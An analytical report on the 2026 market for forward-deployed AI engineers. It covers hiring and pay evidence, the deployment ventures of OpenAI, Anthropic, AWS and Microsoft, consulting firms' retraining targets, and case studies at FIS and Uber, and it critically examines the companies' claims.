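The best available evidence on unfilled posts covers a wider group than FDEs. An earlier Christian & Timbers survey, from December 2025, found that about 70 percent of firms had senior AI roles that stayed open for more than 90 days. It linked the delays to cash offers and signing bonuses 14 to 20 percent above those of 2024. A shortage should produce longer searches and rising offers, but the survey also covered research scientists, some of whom could command signing awards of up to $20 million. Competition for them is little evidence of a shortage of engineers who connect a model to an accounts system. Searches for senior staff also often take months in any market.

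Nazarova also says that hiring an FDE takes months, and recommends that AI companies rent their first ones from a firm, the service that Evil Martians offers. Paraform's *Forward-Deployed Engineers* (2026) says that FDE adverts grew by 300 percent in 2024 while qualified candidates grew by roughly 50 percent, and concludes that the ratio explains why hiring feels impossible. Those growth rates can show that hiring became harder, but not whether it was hard, which depends on the number of candidates per advert. If there were ten qualified candidates for each advert at the beginning of the year, there were still nearly four at the end.

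In January 2025, White House economists reached a similar but more cautious view of AI workers as a whole. They judged in the *AI Talent Report* (2025) that demand was growing faster than the supply of new graduates, "to the limited extent we can assess it".

The wider job market had plenty of workers. LinkedIn reported in January 2026 that hiring worldwide was 20 percent below its level before the pandemic, and that job seekers outnumbered openings by more than at any time since. It also estimated that American universities were producing record numbers of computer science graduates just as companies were hiring few junior software engineers. TelecomLive's *As layoffs across technology industry cross over a lakh* (2026) reports that technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs that year by June. Thousands of programmers were therefore available, so if FDE posts stayed empty, employers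 either didn't think those programmers could do the job, didn't want to train them, or couldn't persuade them to take it.

Google's faster hiring is the clearest sign of urgency. In May 2026 Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, reported hearing that Google had cut its hiring process for FDEs to as few as two interviews in two days, down from four to six over several weeks. According to Huxiu, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, announced the two-day process on LinkedIn. Google may have thought that leaving posts empty or losing good candidates to faster rivals was worse than risking more bad hires. The old process may also have been needlessly slow, and Google had a new organisation to staff, so it would have been in a hurry even with plenty of applicants.

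It is unclear whether employers also lowered their standards, because observers disagree about what the standard was. LinkUp says the jobs require senior engineering skill and ease with clients, so they suit new graduates poorly. Orosz thinks the Google job would suit people early in their careers who might struggle to get an ordinary software engineering job there. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the online storage company Box, said that college careers advisers should be telling students about these jobs. Both views are probably accurate for different employers, since a start-up with one FDE needs somebody who can work alone, while a company hiring hundreds can put beginners on a team with experienced colleagues.

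### Salaries, shares and the premium

Lightcast puts the median advertised salary for forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) at more than $188,000, about 30 percent above the median of about $145,000 for software engineers (Fore). Indeed puts the average base salary for FDEs lower, at $171,911, according to LeadDev. FDE Pulse calculates a median of $135,000 from 111 adverts that listed pay, with a range from $50,000 to $365,000. Because pay varies so widely, the median depends heavily on which employers a site tracks.

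The AI companies pay the most. Some Anthropic jobs pay up to $400,000 a year. Huxiu's *硅谷最抢手的新岗位出现了* (2026) gives a base salary of $170,000 to $200,000 for Anthropic's entry-level FDEs, and a total package of $300,000 to $500,000. It gives a base of at least $210,000 at OpenAI, and says recruiters have made exceptional offers of $400,000, for fully remote work, to FDEs with two years of deployment experience. Deloitte expects to pay $113,100 to $208,300 for an FDE who works with Amazon's cloud, so its maximum is slightly below OpenAI's minimum. Deloitte also says it rarely hires anyone near the top of its range.

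Shares account for much of the difference. By Huxiu's figures, roughly half of an Anthropic FDE's package is something other than base salary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI grant shares over four years. But in May 2026 both companies set up separate businesses to employ more deployment engineers. Orosz expects that any shares those businesses give new hires will probably not be in OpenAI or Anthropic. An engineer there could then help a bank triple its spending on Claude without gaining from a rise in Anthropic's value. Google hires FDEs directly and gives them Google shares. Orosz takes the separate companies as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic don't regard the new engineers as central to the business. If deployment engineers were extremely scarce, they could have insisted on better terms.

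Much of the 30 percent premium could come from seniority rather than scarcity, because Lightcast compared FDEs with software engineers of every level. If half of ordinary software jobs were junior ones at $100,000 and half were senior ones at $190,000, the average would be $145,000. FDE jobs that were all senior would average $190,000, about 30 percent more, even if employers paid nothing extra for deployment skills. LinkUp's description of the jobs as senior supports this explanation. Orosz's account of the Google job is evidence against it, as is Andrews's finding that the role appeals especially to early- and mid-career engineers.

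Location and employer also affect pay. In Andrews's data, 35 percent of FDEs worked in New York and 11 percent in San Francisco, cities where employers pay every kind of engineer more. AI companies also generally pay well. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports LinkedIn data showing median listed pay of $223,000 for a "member of technical staff", a common title in AI labs for people who work between research and engineering. That is about $35,000 more than the median FDE advert offers, so some of the FDE premium may reflect the kind of companies that hire FDEs.

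The job's drawbacks may also raise pay. LeadDev warns of heavy travel and burnout. Orosz thinks experienced developers who love building products may see the work as a step down, and expects their reluctance to continue even as demand rises. Employers may have to pay extra to overcome that reluctance, as they would for night shifts, even if thousands of people have the skills.

Pave, by contrast, found in September 2025 that FDEs earned 9.2 percent less than general software engineers, though 23.7 percent more than customer support engineers. Its data come from what companies pay their staff, which is better evidence than adverts, but they predate most of the boom. Most of the difference between Pave's and Lightcast's figures probably comes from comparing different companies and different measures of pay. If the figures were directly comparable, FDE pay would have risen by more than 40 percent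 relative to that of other software engineers in about a year, which would be strong evidence of a shortage. Settling the question would require following FDEs and other engineers of the same seniority, in the same cities and at the same employers, for several years.

### Does higher pay create more deployment engineers?

A single company can get more engineers by offering high pay. If an FDE at Palantir accepts a $400,000 offer from Anthropic, Anthropic gains an experienced engineer within weeks, but Palantir loses one and the country has the same number as before. The move may still be useful if the engineer does more valuable work in the new job. But when employers compete on pay, the engineers go to the companies with the most money, and a regional hospital that wants to use AI in its billing office is unlikely to be able to match their offers.

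Higher pay increases the number of deployment engineers only when it attracts people from other work. Andrews found that 24 percent of FDEs had been with their employer for less than six months and 37 percent for less than nine, and concluded that the market was growing quickly and competition was increasing. Those figures can't distinguish growth from competition, because a Palantir veteran who has just joined OpenAI and a web developer who has just become an FDE both count as new hires.

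Outsiders seem to want these jobs. Web searches for the job title have grown about sixtyfold in two years. On Glassdoor's forums in India, professionals were asking how the job differs from ordinary software engineering, what the interviews involve and which skills to prepare. The people best placed to switch are probably among the 519,000 AI development workers in CSET's count, who outnumber the FDEs in Christian & Timbers' count by 30 to one. If one in 50 of them switched, that would add more than 10,000 engineers, enough to fill the extra posts Christian & Timbers expects.

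They would still be beginners at deployment. Lee says a project takes six weeks to six months. Someone who became an FDE in July 2026 and went straight from one project to the next would finish a third between November 2026 and the end of 2027. Higher salaries might persuade more people to start, but they can't speed up a customer's security review. So experienced engineers could remain scarce for a year or more after a shortage of applicants had ended.

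JC Christian proposes having junior FDEs work under elite ones on problems they are confident they can solve, according to Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for*. If each of the 2,000 elite engineers took on four or five juniors, there would be 8,000 to 10,000 juniors, roughly the number of extra posts his firm expects. But the most sought-after engineers would then spend part of their week teaching, when their employers want them working with customers.

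## How did AI companies send their own engineers to customers?

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft announced new organisations that hire deployment engineers and embed them with customers. Their budgets total about $9 billion, 90 times what Anthropic pledged for the Academy. Most of the facts in the table come from launch statements by OpenAI (2026), Hellman & Friedman (2026), Amazon and Microsoft. The budget and staff figures for Anthropic's venture, Ode, come from MarketScale.

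| Organisation | Budget | Ownership | Staff | Target customers | Payment terms at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | More than $4 billion | OpenAI has a majority, with 19 partners | About 150 from Tomoro, a firm it agreed to buy | Organisations with complex, demanding work | None given |
| Ode with Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Standalone company backed by Anthropic and investors | 100 engineers | Mid-sized companies | None given |
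| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | $1 billion | Part of AWS | Hundreds at first, then thousands | Organisations past the experimental stage, especially in regulated industries | Business results, not billable hours |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | Part of Microsoft | 6,000, including salespeople | Customers in all markets | None given |

The budgets cover different things. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) reports that the AWS money also pays for marketing, credits and support for partner firms. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows Microsoft, found it unclear whether some of the company's $2.5 billion came from existing consulting budgets. If each of the 6,000 people costs $200,000 a year, $2.5 billion would last about two years.

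### Buying firms and moving staff

OpenAI announced its Deployment Company on 11 May. The private equity firm TPG leads its partners, which include the consulting firms Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. OpenAI plans to spend the new company's funding on expansion and on buying other firms. The first is Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm that had built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. The purchase still needed regulators' approval in May, and OpenAI expected to complete it within months.

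Anthropic had announced its own venture a week earlier, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The new company bought Fractional AI, which built AI systems for clients, and took the name Ode with Anthropic on 15 July. Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, run the new company. Fractional had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months, and MarketScale reports that the partnership ended with the sale.

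Buying a firm is a quick way to get engineers who are used to working together. But the purchases of Tomoro and Fractional, like hiring an FDE away from Palantir, only moved existing engineers to new employers, so both buyers now have to recruit more.

Ode targets the customers least able to compete for these engineers on pay. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as companies that could benefit from AI but lack the staff to build it. In Anthropic's example, engineers meet with the doctors and IT staff of a group of medical practices, learn what takes up their time, and build tools for tasks such as medical coding and requests for insurers' approval.

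AWS and Microsoft drew heavily on people they already had. AWS's effort included its Generative AI Innovation Center, which had built AI systems with customers for three years. Quartz (2026) reports that AWS would hire for some posts and fill others from within. Its parent, Amazon, had cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October, so any shortage at AWS was of particular skills rather than staff in general.

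Microsoft's Frontier Company appears to be largely a reorganisation. Sources told Directions on Microsoft that it looked like a makeover of the company's consulting arm and cloud solution architect programme. Fortune (2026) called all 6,000 staff forward-deployed engineers, but Microsoft calls them "industry and engineering experts", and Directions on Microsoft says the number includes salespeople. Fewer than 6,000 of the staff can therefore build and install an agent, and Microsoft's launch statement doesn't give the exact number.

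When AWS launched its unit, R "Ray" Wang, chief executive of Constellation Research, complained about "fake FDEs" across the industry, not only at AWS. Wang argued that a real FDE improves the supplier's product while solving the customer's problem, and that many of the new ones are sales consultants with a better title. Some reassigned staff may still be very useful, since a consultant who has spent five years with an insurer's systems knows things that a new engineer would need months to learn.

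By December 2026 the oldest of the four organisations was seven months old. That is long enough for a team to finish four short projects, but too short to learn whether customers keep using the systems after the engineers leave.

### From 45 minutes to 45 days

AWS has published the most detailed plan for a customer engagement. It allows 45 minutes to come up with an idea, 45 hours to build a prototype and 45 days for the engagement, though Constellation Research notes that the time varies with the task.

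The first 45 minutes are spent choosing a business problem worth solving, according to Marketing Edge. Managers at the building-materials wholesaler might choose disputes about quantity and price. Forty-five minutes is enough to choose among problems they already understand, but probably too short to discover, for example, that half the disputes come from one depot's badly designed delivery form, which the company could fix without AI.

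In the 45 hours, a little more than a working week, the engineers check whether the customer has the data and infrastructure the idea needs and build a first version. At the wholesaler, they would soon need the price agreements in the sales department's folder. If the sales manager refused to share them, the company would have lost about a week of work rather than three months.

AWS sends a team of five or six engineers for the 45 days, and they work with their own AI agents. Amazon says the agents speed up every phase of the work while the engineers guide and check them. The customer's engineers first watch, then build alongside the team, and finally run the system themselves. AWS leaves them runbooks and documentation, and trains a few of them to help the rest.

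The team also installs what AWS calls a semantic layer, a program that connects to the customer's databases and maps what the records mean and how they relate. For the wholesaler, the map might record that "customer 4471" in the order system is the same builder as "Miller & Sons" in the sales folder. Agents consult the map, so each new one doesn't have to work out these links again. AWS expects to install the layer in almost every engagement. The layer sits in the customer's own AWS account, so the company keeps the knowledge after the engineers leave but also has another reason to stay with AWS.

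Amazon claims that this method cuts deployments "from months to days", but its own record suggests a smaller improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that projects at the Innovation Center originally took six to eight weeks to reach production and that, by December 2025, some took as little as 45 days. Six weeks is 42 days, so the fastest projects had not become any faster. AWS may be doing more in the same time, though. Brian Mitchell, a director at AWS, says customers used to automate single tasks and now want networks of agents that run a whole business process.

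A 45-day schedule also depends on how quickly the customer provides its data, and waiting for data had delayed Palantir's pilots. AWS avoids some of that delay by choosing organisations that have finished experimenting, and many of its customers already store their data with AWS. A customer may still not want to use the result straight away. Xi, of the internet domain company GoDaddy, told Fortune that the company takes its riskier ideas to the Innovation Center and was being careful about fully deploying one of them because it could affect revenue.

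OpenAI's engagements follow a similar order but without set time limits. The engineers first study where AI could be most valuable, then agree with the customer's managers on a few tasks, and then build, test and install the systems.

### The FIS project

Anthropic has also sent its own engineers to FIS, an American company whose software keeps the accounts and payment records of thousands of financial institutions. The two companies built an agent to help banks investigate money laundering, in which criminals pass illegal money through ordinary accounts to hide where it came from. A bank's monitoring software raises an alert when it detects an unusual pattern, such as a dozen cash deposits just below the amount that the bank must report. An investigator then gathers records from several systems, which FIS says takes up most of investigators' time, and decides whether to report the customer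 to the authorities.

When a case opens, the agent collects evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known laundering patterns and sends the riskiest cases to an investigator, who makes the decision. Each conclusion links to the records it is based on. Anthropic's engineers also had to teach FIS's staff enough to build the next agents themselves, for jobs such as credit decisions and fraud prevention.

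In May, FIS (2026) forecast that the agent it sells would cut investigations "from hours to minutes" and, elsewhere in the same press release, "from days to minutes". No bank had deployed the agent yet, and FIS described no comparison with investigators working without it. The first two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank, were still helping to develop it, and Amalgamated Bank (2026) called the project a pilot.

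FIS said it would judge the agent by the cost of each case, the amount of low-value manual work and the time spent on review. All of these would improve if investigators approved whatever the agent suggested, and none of them measures how many launderers the agent misses. A better test would randomly assign similar alerts to investigators with and without the agent. Experienced reviewers could then check both sets of decisions without knowing which ones were made with the agent.

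The agent reached the market on schedule. On 16 October FIS announced that banks could buy it, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, and FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026) reports that the offer extends to American banks that aren't FIS clients. With help from a few visiting engineers, FIS had a product to sell in five and a half months. The launch doesn't show how much time the agent saves a bank.

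Amazon's reported results are also hard to assess. In its launch statement, Amazon says the Innovation Center helped the ride-hailing company Lyft resolve drivers' support issues 87 percent faster, but doesn't say how Lyft measured the change or what else changed at the same time. Gary Brantley, chief information officer of the National Football League, says fans' and broadcasters' engagement with the league's new AI products was "measurable from day one", but gives no measurement.

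### Why OpenAI and Anthropic brought in investors

AWS and Microsoft kept their deployment engineers in-house. Francessca Vasquez, who leads the AWS organisation, told Channel Dive that it is a separate business unit but not a standalone company. OpenAI and Anthropic set up separate companies and brought in outside investors.

One reason is money, since AI companies have to pay deployment engineers before their projects bring in revenue, and they already spend enormous sums on computing. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model" and that the new firm would bring in capital and extra staff to do the work. Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, can pay for such a unit from their large, profitable businesses.

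The investors also bring customers. A private equity firm buys companies, tries to make them more profitable and later sells them, so it has a motive to introduce AI and the influence to make managers consider it. OpenAI says its partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. An investor can introduce OpenAI to dozens of them, which spares it the large sales force it would need to win them one at a time. But an investor with a stake in OpenAI's venture has a reason to recommend OpenAI even when another supplier's model would suit the company better.

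A separate company can also be run differently, and OpenAI says it wanted the Deployment Company to develop its own pace and way of working. Consulting is less profitable than software, as the gross margins of Accenture and Palantir suggest, and engineers who travel to customers need different managers and pay from researchers who train models. Separation may also make an AI company's own accounts look better, but this is a weaker explanation for OpenAI because a company normally has to include the results of a subsidiary it controls in its accounts.

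Both ventures risk annoying the consulting firms that already sell Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Ode as a direct competitor to the largest of these firms. Anthropic tries to limit the conflict by having consulting firms lead the work for the biggest companies while Ode serves mid-sized ones. That division may not last if Ode's engineers do well and a large bank asks for them. OpenAI instead let some consulting firms invest in its venture, including Bain, Capgemini and McKinsey. Five months later, all three had engineers in the first cohorts of Anthropic's Academy, so they evidently don't intend to depend on one AI company.

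Some customers also work with more than one provider. Microsoft names Novo Nordisk among the companies its engineers have helped, and Novo Nordisk also has engineers at the Academy. Microsoft advertises that customers can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or others for each task, while an engineer from OpenAI's or Anthropic's venture is there to install one company's models.

### What payment by outcome changes

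Consulting firms have traditionally charged for their staff's time. This puts most of the risk on the customer, who pays more if a project runs late and still pays if it fails. The firm also has little reason to hurry, because if its engineers use AI to finish in half the time, it can bill for only half the hours.

A fixed price reverses this, because a supplier that finishes early keeps the difference. But the supplier loses money if the wholesaler's sales manager takes a month to give it access to the folder, so it will want the customer to promise access to the data before work begins. Under strict payment by outcome, the supplier earns its fee only if the customer gets an agreed result, such as a lower cost per dispute.

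AWS's terms fall between the two. Amazon says it structures deployments around "shared goals and business results", and Constellation Research describes fixed prices based on outcomes. That could mean a set fee for a working system or a fee that depends on what the system saves. With a set fee, the wholesaler would have to pay AWS for a working agent even if the clerks ignored it.

The other companies use the word "outcome" more loosely. Microsoft promises work "based on measurable business outcomes", and Taylor says Ode helps clients adopt AI "with a focus on outcomes", but neither company said in its launch statement that customers pay less if the outcomes aren't achieved. Fortune's description of Microsoft as "effectively underwriting the last mile" of AI therefore goes further than what Microsoft promised. WinBuzzer (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed prices for its venture.

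Payment by outcome would also affect which customers get help. Suppose five engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, spend 45 days on the wholesaler's agent. Their time costs the supplier about $123,000. The clerks handle 600 disputes a month at half an hour each, or 300 hours. If the agent halves that time and a clerk costs $30 an hour, the wholesaler saves $4,500 a month, or $54,000 a year. Even if the supplier took all the savings, it would need more than two years to recover its costs. A company with ten times as many disputes would save $540,000 a year from much the same engineering work. Suppliers paid by outcome will therefore prefer large customers and tasks that come up thousands of times a month, which puts the mid-sized companies that Ode wants to serve at a disadvantage.

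A cloud provider such as AWS can afford to be more generous because it also charges for the computing that an agent uses. It may profit from a project even if the fee doesn't cover the engineers' time. It also gains if the agent uses more computing than it needs, so a customer could subtract the cost of running the agent when calculating the savings.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as success. They need a record of how long disputes took before the agent was introduced, which many companies don't have. If disputes fall because the wholesaler hired better drivers, the supplier shouldn't get the credit. And a result measured on day 45, with six engineers still in the building, may be better than the result a year later. These questions are easier to settle for invoices than for the quality of managers' decisions, so payment by outcome will steer projects towards work that is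 easy to count.

### Can the work grow faster than the staff?

Critics doubt that a deployment business can grow faster than its headcount, because it needs more engineers to take on more customers, while a software company can sell the same program to a thousand more customers at little extra cost. At OpenAI's venture, for example, if Tomoro's 150 people worked in teams of five and each team finished eight 45-day projects a year, they would complete 240 projects a year. They would need more than eight years to do one project at each of the 2,000 businesses that the partners sponsor, and more than a million businesses use OpenAI's products.

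Ode argues that a few excellent engineers can do the work of many ordinary consultants. A Blackstone executive called them "special forces", in contrast to an army of FDEs, according to MarketScale. More than half of Ode's engineers have founded companies, so they are probably used to handling a whole project alone. But such people are in the shortest supply, so relying on them makes hiring harder.

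Taylor also sees a path to trillion-dollar scale. If that refers to Ode's market value, and investors valued Ode at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need $100 billion in revenue a year. At a generous $1 million of revenue per engineer, that would take 100,000 engineers. Ode could reach that size with a small group of elite engineers only if most of its revenue came from something it could sell repeatedly.

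The companies hope to build such reusable products from their work for customers, as Palantir did with Foundry. OpenAI says its engineers will turn solutions that work for one customer into patterns for others, and AWS reuses its semantic layer. FIS took this further and can sell its agent for investigating money laundering to hundreds of banks without sending Anthropic's engineers to each one. But banks investigate laundering in similar ways, and FIS already held many of the records, whereas the wholesaler's rules about late delivery notes and difficult builders would be of little use to anyone else.

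AWS also relies on AI agents to do more of the building. According to CIO Dive, it wants agents to keep running in the customer's business after the human team leaves. If customers can then manage alone, AWS can send the engineers elsewhere. But Mitchell expects the engineers will often stay to take on more tasks for the same customer. That would be good for revenue per customer but leave fewer engineers for new customers.

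Another way to grow is to use other companies' staff. In June, Vasquez said customers might one day want engagements led by an outside firm, but added, "I don't think we're fully there yet." AWS has since launched a programme for such engagements. Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* describes dedicated teams inside consulting firms, with AWS credentials and a set of reusable tools for building agents. The tools may reduce the number of engineers each project needs, but the consulting firms still have to find and pay those engineers.

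## How did consulting firms and customers build their own teams?

Consulting firms planned to train many of their deployment engineers from existing staff. Unlike poaching, this adds to the number of people who can do the job. The largest firms have many employees to choose from. Accenture has 799,000, according to The Next Web's *Google and Accenture are putting 1,000 engineers inside client offices*. Some customers also had good software engineers. Uber, the ride-hailing company, sent about 30 of its engineers to work beside its finance, legal and human resources staff.

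### Trained, certified and deployed

The biggest numbers in the consulting firms' announcements are for people who take a course. In December 2025 Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Anthropic didn't say how many of them were FDEs, whom Accenture calls "reinvention deployed engineers". Accenture was also giving tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so many of the trainees may be learning to write software with Claude rather than to install an agent for a client.

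Accenture gave a fuller breakdown of its work with Google Cloud. CIO Dive reports that nearly 50,000 Accenture staff had trained in Google's technology, and that the firm wanted 1,000 forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) and, within a year, 20,000 people with Google Cloud certificates. The FDE target works out to one for every 50 people trained. At the same ratio, the 30,000 people trained on Claude would include about 600 FDEs.

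The 1,000 FDEs are a goal, although IT之家 reported that Accenture was already sending them to customers. The Next Web points out that Accenture could hire them or retrain its own staff, and only hiring would create new jobs.

In July 2026 Cognizant (2026), another large consulting firm, promised 5,000 "Frontier Certified Engineers", who build and maintain agents, and 10,000 "Frontier Business Operators", who manage agents and human staff. It set no date for either total. Forrester attributes the 5,000 to a new Cognizant unit for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but Cognizant's own announcement covers the whole company. The Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) plans to convert up to 1.5 percent of its workforce, or 8,900 people, into deployment engineers, according to The Next Web.

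| Firm | People | What the number counts | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | About 30,000 | Staff trained on Claude | Target |
| Accenture | Nearly 50,000 | Staff trained in Google's technology | Reached |
| Accenture | 20,000 | Staff with Google Cloud certificates | Target, within a year |
| Accenture | 1,000 | FDEs working with Google's AI | Target |
| Cognizant | 40,000 | Staff in certification | Unclear how many had finished |
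| Cognizant | 5,000 | Certified engineers | Target, first group due by the end of 2026 |
| Cognizant | 10,000 | Business operators | Target, first group due by the end of 2026 |
| TCS | 8,900 | Deployment engineers | Target |

The three firms' targets for engineers add up to 14,900, not far below the 17,000 FDEs that Christian & Timbers counted in the United States. If the firms meet those targets by retraining staff, they will relieve a shortage more than any pay rise would. But none of the figures shows how many engineers are working with clients, and the training figures may count some people twice, since an Accenture engineer can take both Google's and Anthropic's courses.

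Cognizant's announcement describes one team that had already finished a job, made up of an engineer and an operator. They rebuilt the account managers' work at a large food service company around 17 agents. Cognizant says this saved each manager about 11 hours a week, but didn't explain how it measured the saving. Accenture and Google Cloud named one success, an agent that helped YouTube's customer service handle a surge in demand for American football broadcasts and cut the average time per enquiry by 37 percent. YouTube and Google Cloud have the same owner, so the project is weak evidence of how Accenture's engineers would do in an unfamiliar company.

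Deloitte provides FDEs together with Google, but its most prominent figures are about AI products rather than FDEs. It has a library of more than 1,000 ready-made agents for particular industries. More than 25,000 of its staff can use Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies, and it plans to extend that to 100,000. A ready-made agent saves some programming, but somebody still has to connect it to the client's records and configure it to handle the client's exceptions. PwC formed a partnership with Palantir to supply FDEs "at scale", in Forrester's words, but that phrase doesn't specify how many.

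### Money from the AI suppliers

Suppliers pay for some of this training. In March 2026 Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network, a free membership program for firms that help companies adopt Claude, and committed an initial $100 million to it for the year. The money covers training, technical support, sales support and joint marketing, according to Chowdhry's *Anthropic*. Anthropic also planned to make its partner team five times larger, partly so that its engineers could help on clients' projects.

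Google Cloud (2026) announced a larger fund, worth $750 million, in April. Consulting firms, software companies and resellers can use it to look for promising uses of AI, build prototypes, install agents, train staff and bring in Google's own FDEs. Bloomberg Government's *Google Sets Up $750 Million Fund for Consultants to Adopt AI* (2026) reports that Google intended to spend the money over 12 months and give some firms early access to new Gemini models. If Google Cloud split the fund equally among its 120,000 partners, each would get $6,250, about enough to pay a senior engineer for a week and a half. Google will have to concentrate the money on a small number of firms for it to have much effect.

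Some consulting firms made their own pledges alongside Google's fund. The Next Web's *Google puts $750 million behind the consultants it needs* (2026) lists $400 million from PwC, $100 million from KPMG and 5,000 engineers from the Japanese firm NTT DATA. The firms have good reason to invest because partners can earn up to $7.05 for every dollar customers spend on Google Cloud.

### New work or a new title?

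Consulting firms were sending teams to their clients long before they called anyone a forward-deployed engineer (FDE), so some of the new engineers may be doing their old jobs under a new title. Forrester's first impression, in December 2025, was that Deloitte's practice looked like a rebrand. Forrester took the role more seriously after four technology suppliers committed about $9 billion to similar teams. That spending is good evidence that suppliers believe in the job, but it doesn't show whether Deloitte's consultants now work differently.

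The firms' main answer is that their engineers write the software themselves. In an advert for a senior post, Cognizant requires FDEs at every level to "write, debug, and ship production-grade code" and says they are not "slide-deck architects". In its July announcement, Cognizant also claims that its engineers, unlike other companies' FDEs, know the client's industry and remain responsible for a system after it goes into use.

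Cognizant's two descriptions of the job partly conflict. In its advert, Cognizant favours engineers who leave the client's staff able to maintain and extend the system, but in its announcement it offers "permanence". Clients that have learned to run their own agents have less need of a permanent consultant, so Cognizant earns less from them.

Accenture's work also resembles traditional consulting in some respects. The Next Web reports that its chief executive, Julie Sweet, described a team of engineers, data specialists and experts in business processes that began with one client's invoices. In 8 to 12 weeks, the team mapped the process, connected the data, built a system of agents and wrote a plan for expanding it. Building the system counters the criticism that only the job title is new. But the team then handed the work to Accenture colleagues who hadn't spent those weeks learning how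 the client handles invoices. Forrester considers it an open question whether consulting firms can supply thousands of FDEs without slipping back into ordinary projects.

A new title may still help companies attract better engineers. Nazarova says that when Palantir gave its existing engineers a new title, strong programmers began to want jobs working with clients. If the same happens at Accenture or Cognizant, their client work could improve.

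### Uber's two-week pods

By July 2026 nearly all of Uber's software engineers were using AI tools, and Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology officer, wanted the rest of the company to use them too. State of AI's *Uber's "Agentic Pods" Show What Happens When AI Moves Beyond Engineering* (2026) summarises Naga's account of how Uber tried to do this. Uber chose about 30 of the engineers who were best with AI and paired each with an expert from a business department. Over two months it ran 16 of these "agentic pods", each for ten working days in a different part of the business.

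The engineer spent the first two days watching the expert work and writing down every step. On the third day they chose a task to automate, based on how often it came up, how much it mattered and whether they had the data. They built an agent on the fourth and fifth days, spent the next four testing it with other people who did the same job, and put it into use on the tenth. Testing with colleagues shows whether the agent suits the job or only one person's habits. At the building-materials wholesaler, a second clerk might say that nobody else approves claims under $50 without checking them.

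Naga reported large time savings. Financial pacing reports, which compare results with the plan, took ten minutes instead of two days. An analysis of how to divide capital among 150 cities went from 15 hours to 30 minutes, and quality checks on marketing web pages went from two weeks to 50 minutes. It also reported that an automated self-service system had replaced 9,000 customer support workflows that staff had built by hand.

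The pods were also cheap. If each of the 30 engineers served for two weeks at a salary of $200,000 a year, their time cost about $230,000 in total. The same amount would pay a team of five at that salary for about two 45-day engagements. Uber's engineers could start quickly because they already knew the company's systems and had no contract to negotiate.

### What Uber's figures leave out

Naga's figures don't include how often anyone does these tasks. A two-day report takes more than 800 hours a year if written weekly, but only 64 if written quarterly. It is also unclear whether the ten minutes include time for a person to check the numbers. The two weeks for checking web pages may have been mostly waiting, in which case the agent saved much less than two weeks of work. Naga also gave results for only four tasks from 16 pods, and these were presumably some of the best results.

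Some of the savings may not come from AI either. Naga said the biggest gains came from redesigning a whole workflow, which included removing approvals and handing work between fewer people. A company can remove an approval without AI. If the approval was there to catch mistakes, the harm from removing it may not appear for months.

The published results also leave out the cost of running the agents, which Uber had reason to watch. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company spent its 2026 AI budget within the first few months of the year. In May Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said of the connection between AI use and useful new features for consumers, "That link is not there yet." Although AI with Alec's newsletter *AIWA "The One Thing" #27* argues that the pods supplied the missing link, they supplied part of it at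 most, because Macdonald was talking about features in Uber's app and the published results concern internal work.

An older Uber project reduced working time by much less. Uber's *Scaling AI in Legal* describes an agent that reviews the changes other companies' lawyers make to draft contracts. It suggests whether to accept, reject or rewrite each change, and an Uber lawyer decides. The team worked on the agent from early 2024 through 2025 and went through four major versions. The agent cut the average time to review a contract by a little over 20 percent, compared with 97 percent or more for the three tasks that Naga timed.

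Better models and tools probably explain some of the difference, since Uber built the legal agent before today's software for running agents was widely available. The legal work also needs more checking by lawyers, because the agent's decisions were only 91 percent accurate. When a person has to check every decision, 20 percent is probably more realistic.

### Knowing the business and knowing the models

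According to State of AI, other companies can copy the pods without being as large as Uber. They can certainly copy the two days of watching, but the ten-day deadline will be harder to meet because Uber had already done much of the preparation. It has more than 5,000 engineers and runs more than 1,500 agents a month, which reach its internal systems through MCP connectors, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. More than 90 percent of its finance staff already used AI tools routinely, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. The 30 engineers made up less than 1 percent of Uber's total, whereas the wholesaler might have three programmers, all busy maintaining the accounts system.

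Uber's rival Lyft, which has also had help from Amazon's engineers, divides the work differently. In *Let Domain Experts Build the Agents* (Lorica, 2026), Akshay Sharma and Nick Ung, who work on AI at Lyft, describe a platform on which experts in the business build agents for customers to use, while engineers provide the tools. The tools include automatic checks on the experts' instructions and tests of the steps an agent takes. This approach needs fewer engineers per agent, but somebody has to build the platform first.

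Uber and Lyft are technology companies, so their success doesn't show that a bank or a drugmaker could do the same. Morgan Stanley, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Novo Nordisk all have engineers in the Academy's first cohorts, and will provide a better test when those engineers finish their projects in 2027.

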